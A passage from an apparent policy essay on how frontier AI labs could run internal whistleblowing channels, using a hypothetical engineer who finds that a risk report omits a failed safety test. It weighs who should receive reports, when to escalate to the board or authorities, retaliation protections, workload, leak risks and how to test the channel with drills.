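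Other proposals are mostly about who should run the channel. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) recommends that internal auditors act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers and take cases to the board, though it acknowledges that this isn't a typical job for auditors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that the teams carrying out safety measures be separate from those making independent decisions about them.

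David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the fall of 2026. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that labs should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy, but that as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on keeping airplanes or reactors safe. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of his critique "substantial and correct." A lab could start by hiring its intake officer from aviation or nuclear power. An accident investigator would know how to secure evidence and question a defensive team, and could leave the machine learning questions to the reviewer.

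### Who should receive the report?

The table applies the four tests for a recipient to the engineer's case. An ombudsperson is a neutral official who hears concerns in confidence and helps people find a route, but usually doesn't make decisions.

| Recipient | Allowed to see it? | Able to assess it? | Able to act? | Not implicated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager's superior | Yes | Usually | Yes | Doubtful, if he relied on the report |
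| Compliance | With advance clearance | Who decided and what they knew, but not the test itself | Can escalate | Usually |
| Legal | Usually | The law, but not the test | Can advise | Must protect the company |
| Safety officer | Yes | Yes | Often | No, if he approved the report |
| Ombudsperson | With advance clearance | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Board members | Yes | With expert help | Yes, as a group | Usually, if they aren't executives |
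| Outside assessor | As far as the contract allows | Yes | No | Mostly, though the lab pays or chooses many of them |

No single role passes all four tests, so the ten-day route divides the work. Compliance or internal audit can receive the report, a researcher can assess it, and an executive can act on it. Directors can step in if they fail.

The legal team is a poor choice to run the process because its duty is to the company. Its lawyers may still help an employee who raises a concern, since a lawyer who learns that a risk report is misleading has good reason to want it corrected.

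Directors may not use all the power they have to act on safety concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that under agreements with two state attorneys general, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. If the engineer worked at OpenAI and her case reached the Safety and Security Committee, the committee could not legitimately cite the cost to investors of a delay as a reason to reject it.

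Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. This is almost exactly what is needed in the engineer's case. Anthropic could make the power more useful by telling staff how to ask the trust for a review.

The White House accord calls for an independent board committee that receives reports from safety teams and auditors and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The six companies aim to hold a meeting of such a committee by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A lab could add staff concerns to the committee's duties in one sentence. The lab would also need a director on call before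 each launch, because a committee that meets four times a year can't answer an appeal in two days.

### When to skip a level, and when to go outside

The engineer could start by asking her manager. If he made an honest mistake, he could correct it that afternoon. But if she asks him on Monday and an anonymous report arrives on Tuesday, he will know who sent it. She should probably ask him only if she would be willing to sign a report.

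The route should skip anyone who made the disputed decision, could alter the evidence, has already ignored the concern or can't answer in time. A concern about the executive who would decide the case, or about the person running the channel, should go straight to the board committee.

She doesn't have to finish the internal process before going to the authorities. Going to them early becomes much more reasonable if the committee misses its deadline, records start to disappear or the danger is imminent. If the lab publishes a risk report that hides a failed test, it may also be making a false statement that SB 53 forbids. In that case she could tell the attorney general. LawAI thinks all employees can most likely report a violation of the law through the internal channel SB 53 requires, even if they aren't covered employees.

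Employees who report internally also risk retaliation. AIWI cites research finding that they account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most whistleblowers try internal channels first, so internal reporters would make up most of these cases even if internal channels were no more dangerous than external ones. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only internally and not to the SEC. That could matter a lot if the engineer thinks the omission also misled investors.

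AIWI therefore recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. With ten days left, she should do this on the first day. If she is mainly unsure whether the failed test matters, she can also use AIWI's Third Opinion service to question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

Going to the government may protect her better than it protects the public, at least within ten days. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites an AIWI survey of lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They may be too pessimistic, but a state office that learned of the model on day 7 would have to work very fast to stop the launch.

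### Would it create too much work?

A hypothetical lab with 5,000 staff that gets 1.5 reports per 100 employees a year would receive 75 reports. If a fifth of them concerned AI safety and each of those took 20 hours, the lab would spend 300 hours a year on these 15 reports, or about a sixth of one full-time job.

The inputs are guesses, except for the reporting rate, which is close to the NAVEX median. But the workload would be manageable even if the guesses were badly wrong. With five times as many AI safety reports, each taking twice as long, the total would be 3,000 hours, or fewer than two full-time jobs.

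Timing is a more serious problem than the total, because reports will probably bunch up before launches, when the best reviewers are busiest. The lab can reserve the ten-day route for concerns, such as the failed monitor, that are tied to a date and involve either severe harm or a breach of its safety framework. Other concerns, usually including the biased chatbot, can take a month.

The effort may also catch problems that other checks miss. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites figures from other industries in which whistleblowers exposed 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Leaving a test out of a report isn't necessarily fraud, but insiders may likewise know about it when the official paperwork looks fine.

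### Would it leak secrets or undermine managers?

Transformer reports that executives fear whistleblowing could make their companies unmanageable or give staff an excuse to release trade secrets. The usual reply, it reports, is that a good channel gives staff an outlet for their concerns and makes them less likely to take their documents elsewhere.

The reply is mostly right about leaks. Under the ten-day route, a handful of people see the evidence, on the lab's own systems. Without that route, staff still talk about their concerns. By September 2026, researchers had started groups such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to press for stronger safeguards, according to The Irish Times. Nothing indicates that the coalition leaked anything, but a lab has much less control over what people say in an encrypted chat than over what they put in a report.

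A channel won't stop a determined leaker, and some employees will go to the press because they lost their case. But the lab can avoid turning people who made a mistake while reporting into leakers. In a statement carried by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders said in October that the company would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Putting that commitment in the reporting policy, with an example or two, would mean more to staff than a post on X.

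A manager who expects others to second-guess him may put less in writing or delay decisions he should make himself. But the ten-day route gives him a hearing, and it starts with a question about facts, not his competence. Other industries give junior staff much more power. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Toyota, where any production-line worker who suspects a safety or quality problem can pull a cable to stop the line.

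### Would arguments ever end?

Some people will keep reopening a decision that went against them. OpenAI's policy asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it was, OpenAI says, disagreement alone doesn't mean that something went wrong.

That is a sensible standard, but the dissenting employee can't always apply it. The engineer doesn't know what her manager intended or what the executives discussed. Someone who can see the records should apply the standard for her and write down the answer.

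Once a case is closed, the lab should reopen it only for new evidence, a conflict of interest that the first check missed, or a relevant change in the model or its use. If a second engineer complains about the same test, he gets the written decision, minus any secrets he isn't allowed to see. If the lab later gives the model access to more systems, the old decision may no longer hold, and he should get a new review.

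### How would the lab know it works?

The most direct way to test the route is a drill, in which an auditor submits a realistic report involving a fictional model and a hidden conflict of interest. The auditor records whether the conflict check catches the conflict, how long the report takes to reach someone who can understand it, and whether anyone tries to find out who wrote it. The people running the channel should know that drills take place but not which reports are drills, and the auditor should end each drill before anybody accuses a real employee.

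Hastings-Woodhouse cites as a precedent CRITIC, the system that US agencies use to send urgent warnings to the President and other top officials. In its first year, it cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still practices with simulated messages, aiming to deliver them in under ten minutes. AI labs may place less importance on practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rated the frameworks of 12 companies, found that OpenAI had made safety drills a lower priority.

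A few successful drills are only weak evidence that the route works. If a lab runs quarterly drills and passes all four in a year, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. If it runs monthly drills and passes all twelve, that limit falls to 22%. Monthly drills would therefore be far more informative, and they would require few resources.

For real reports, the lab should measure how often the decision came before the launch or other event the report was about. The average time to decision can hide the worst failures. If nine cases take two days each and a tenth takes 60, the average is under eight days, which sounds acceptable even though the tenth decision may have come after the launch.

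The lab should also track the share of reports that changed something, such as a launch date, a safeguard or the text of a risk report. There is no correct figure, but a share that stays at zero for years may mean the channel is a formality, and a share of 100% may mean staff report only when they are certain. With only 15 reports a year, the share will also vary by chance. If a fifth of those reports warrant a change, the lab should expect three changes a year but could easily see one or five.

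AIWI suggests tracking how many people report anonymously, how many suffer retaliation and how satisfied people who report are with the process. Satisfaction is hard to interpret because people who lose their case tend to be unhappy with how the company handled it. Asking them separately whether the written decision addressed the concern they raised would help.

The easiest check on the route doesn't depend on anyone having filed a report. Each quarter, the lab could ask a random sample of staff where they would take a concern about their own manager and how soon they would get an answer. If employees have to look this up, the lab can fix the problem within a week.
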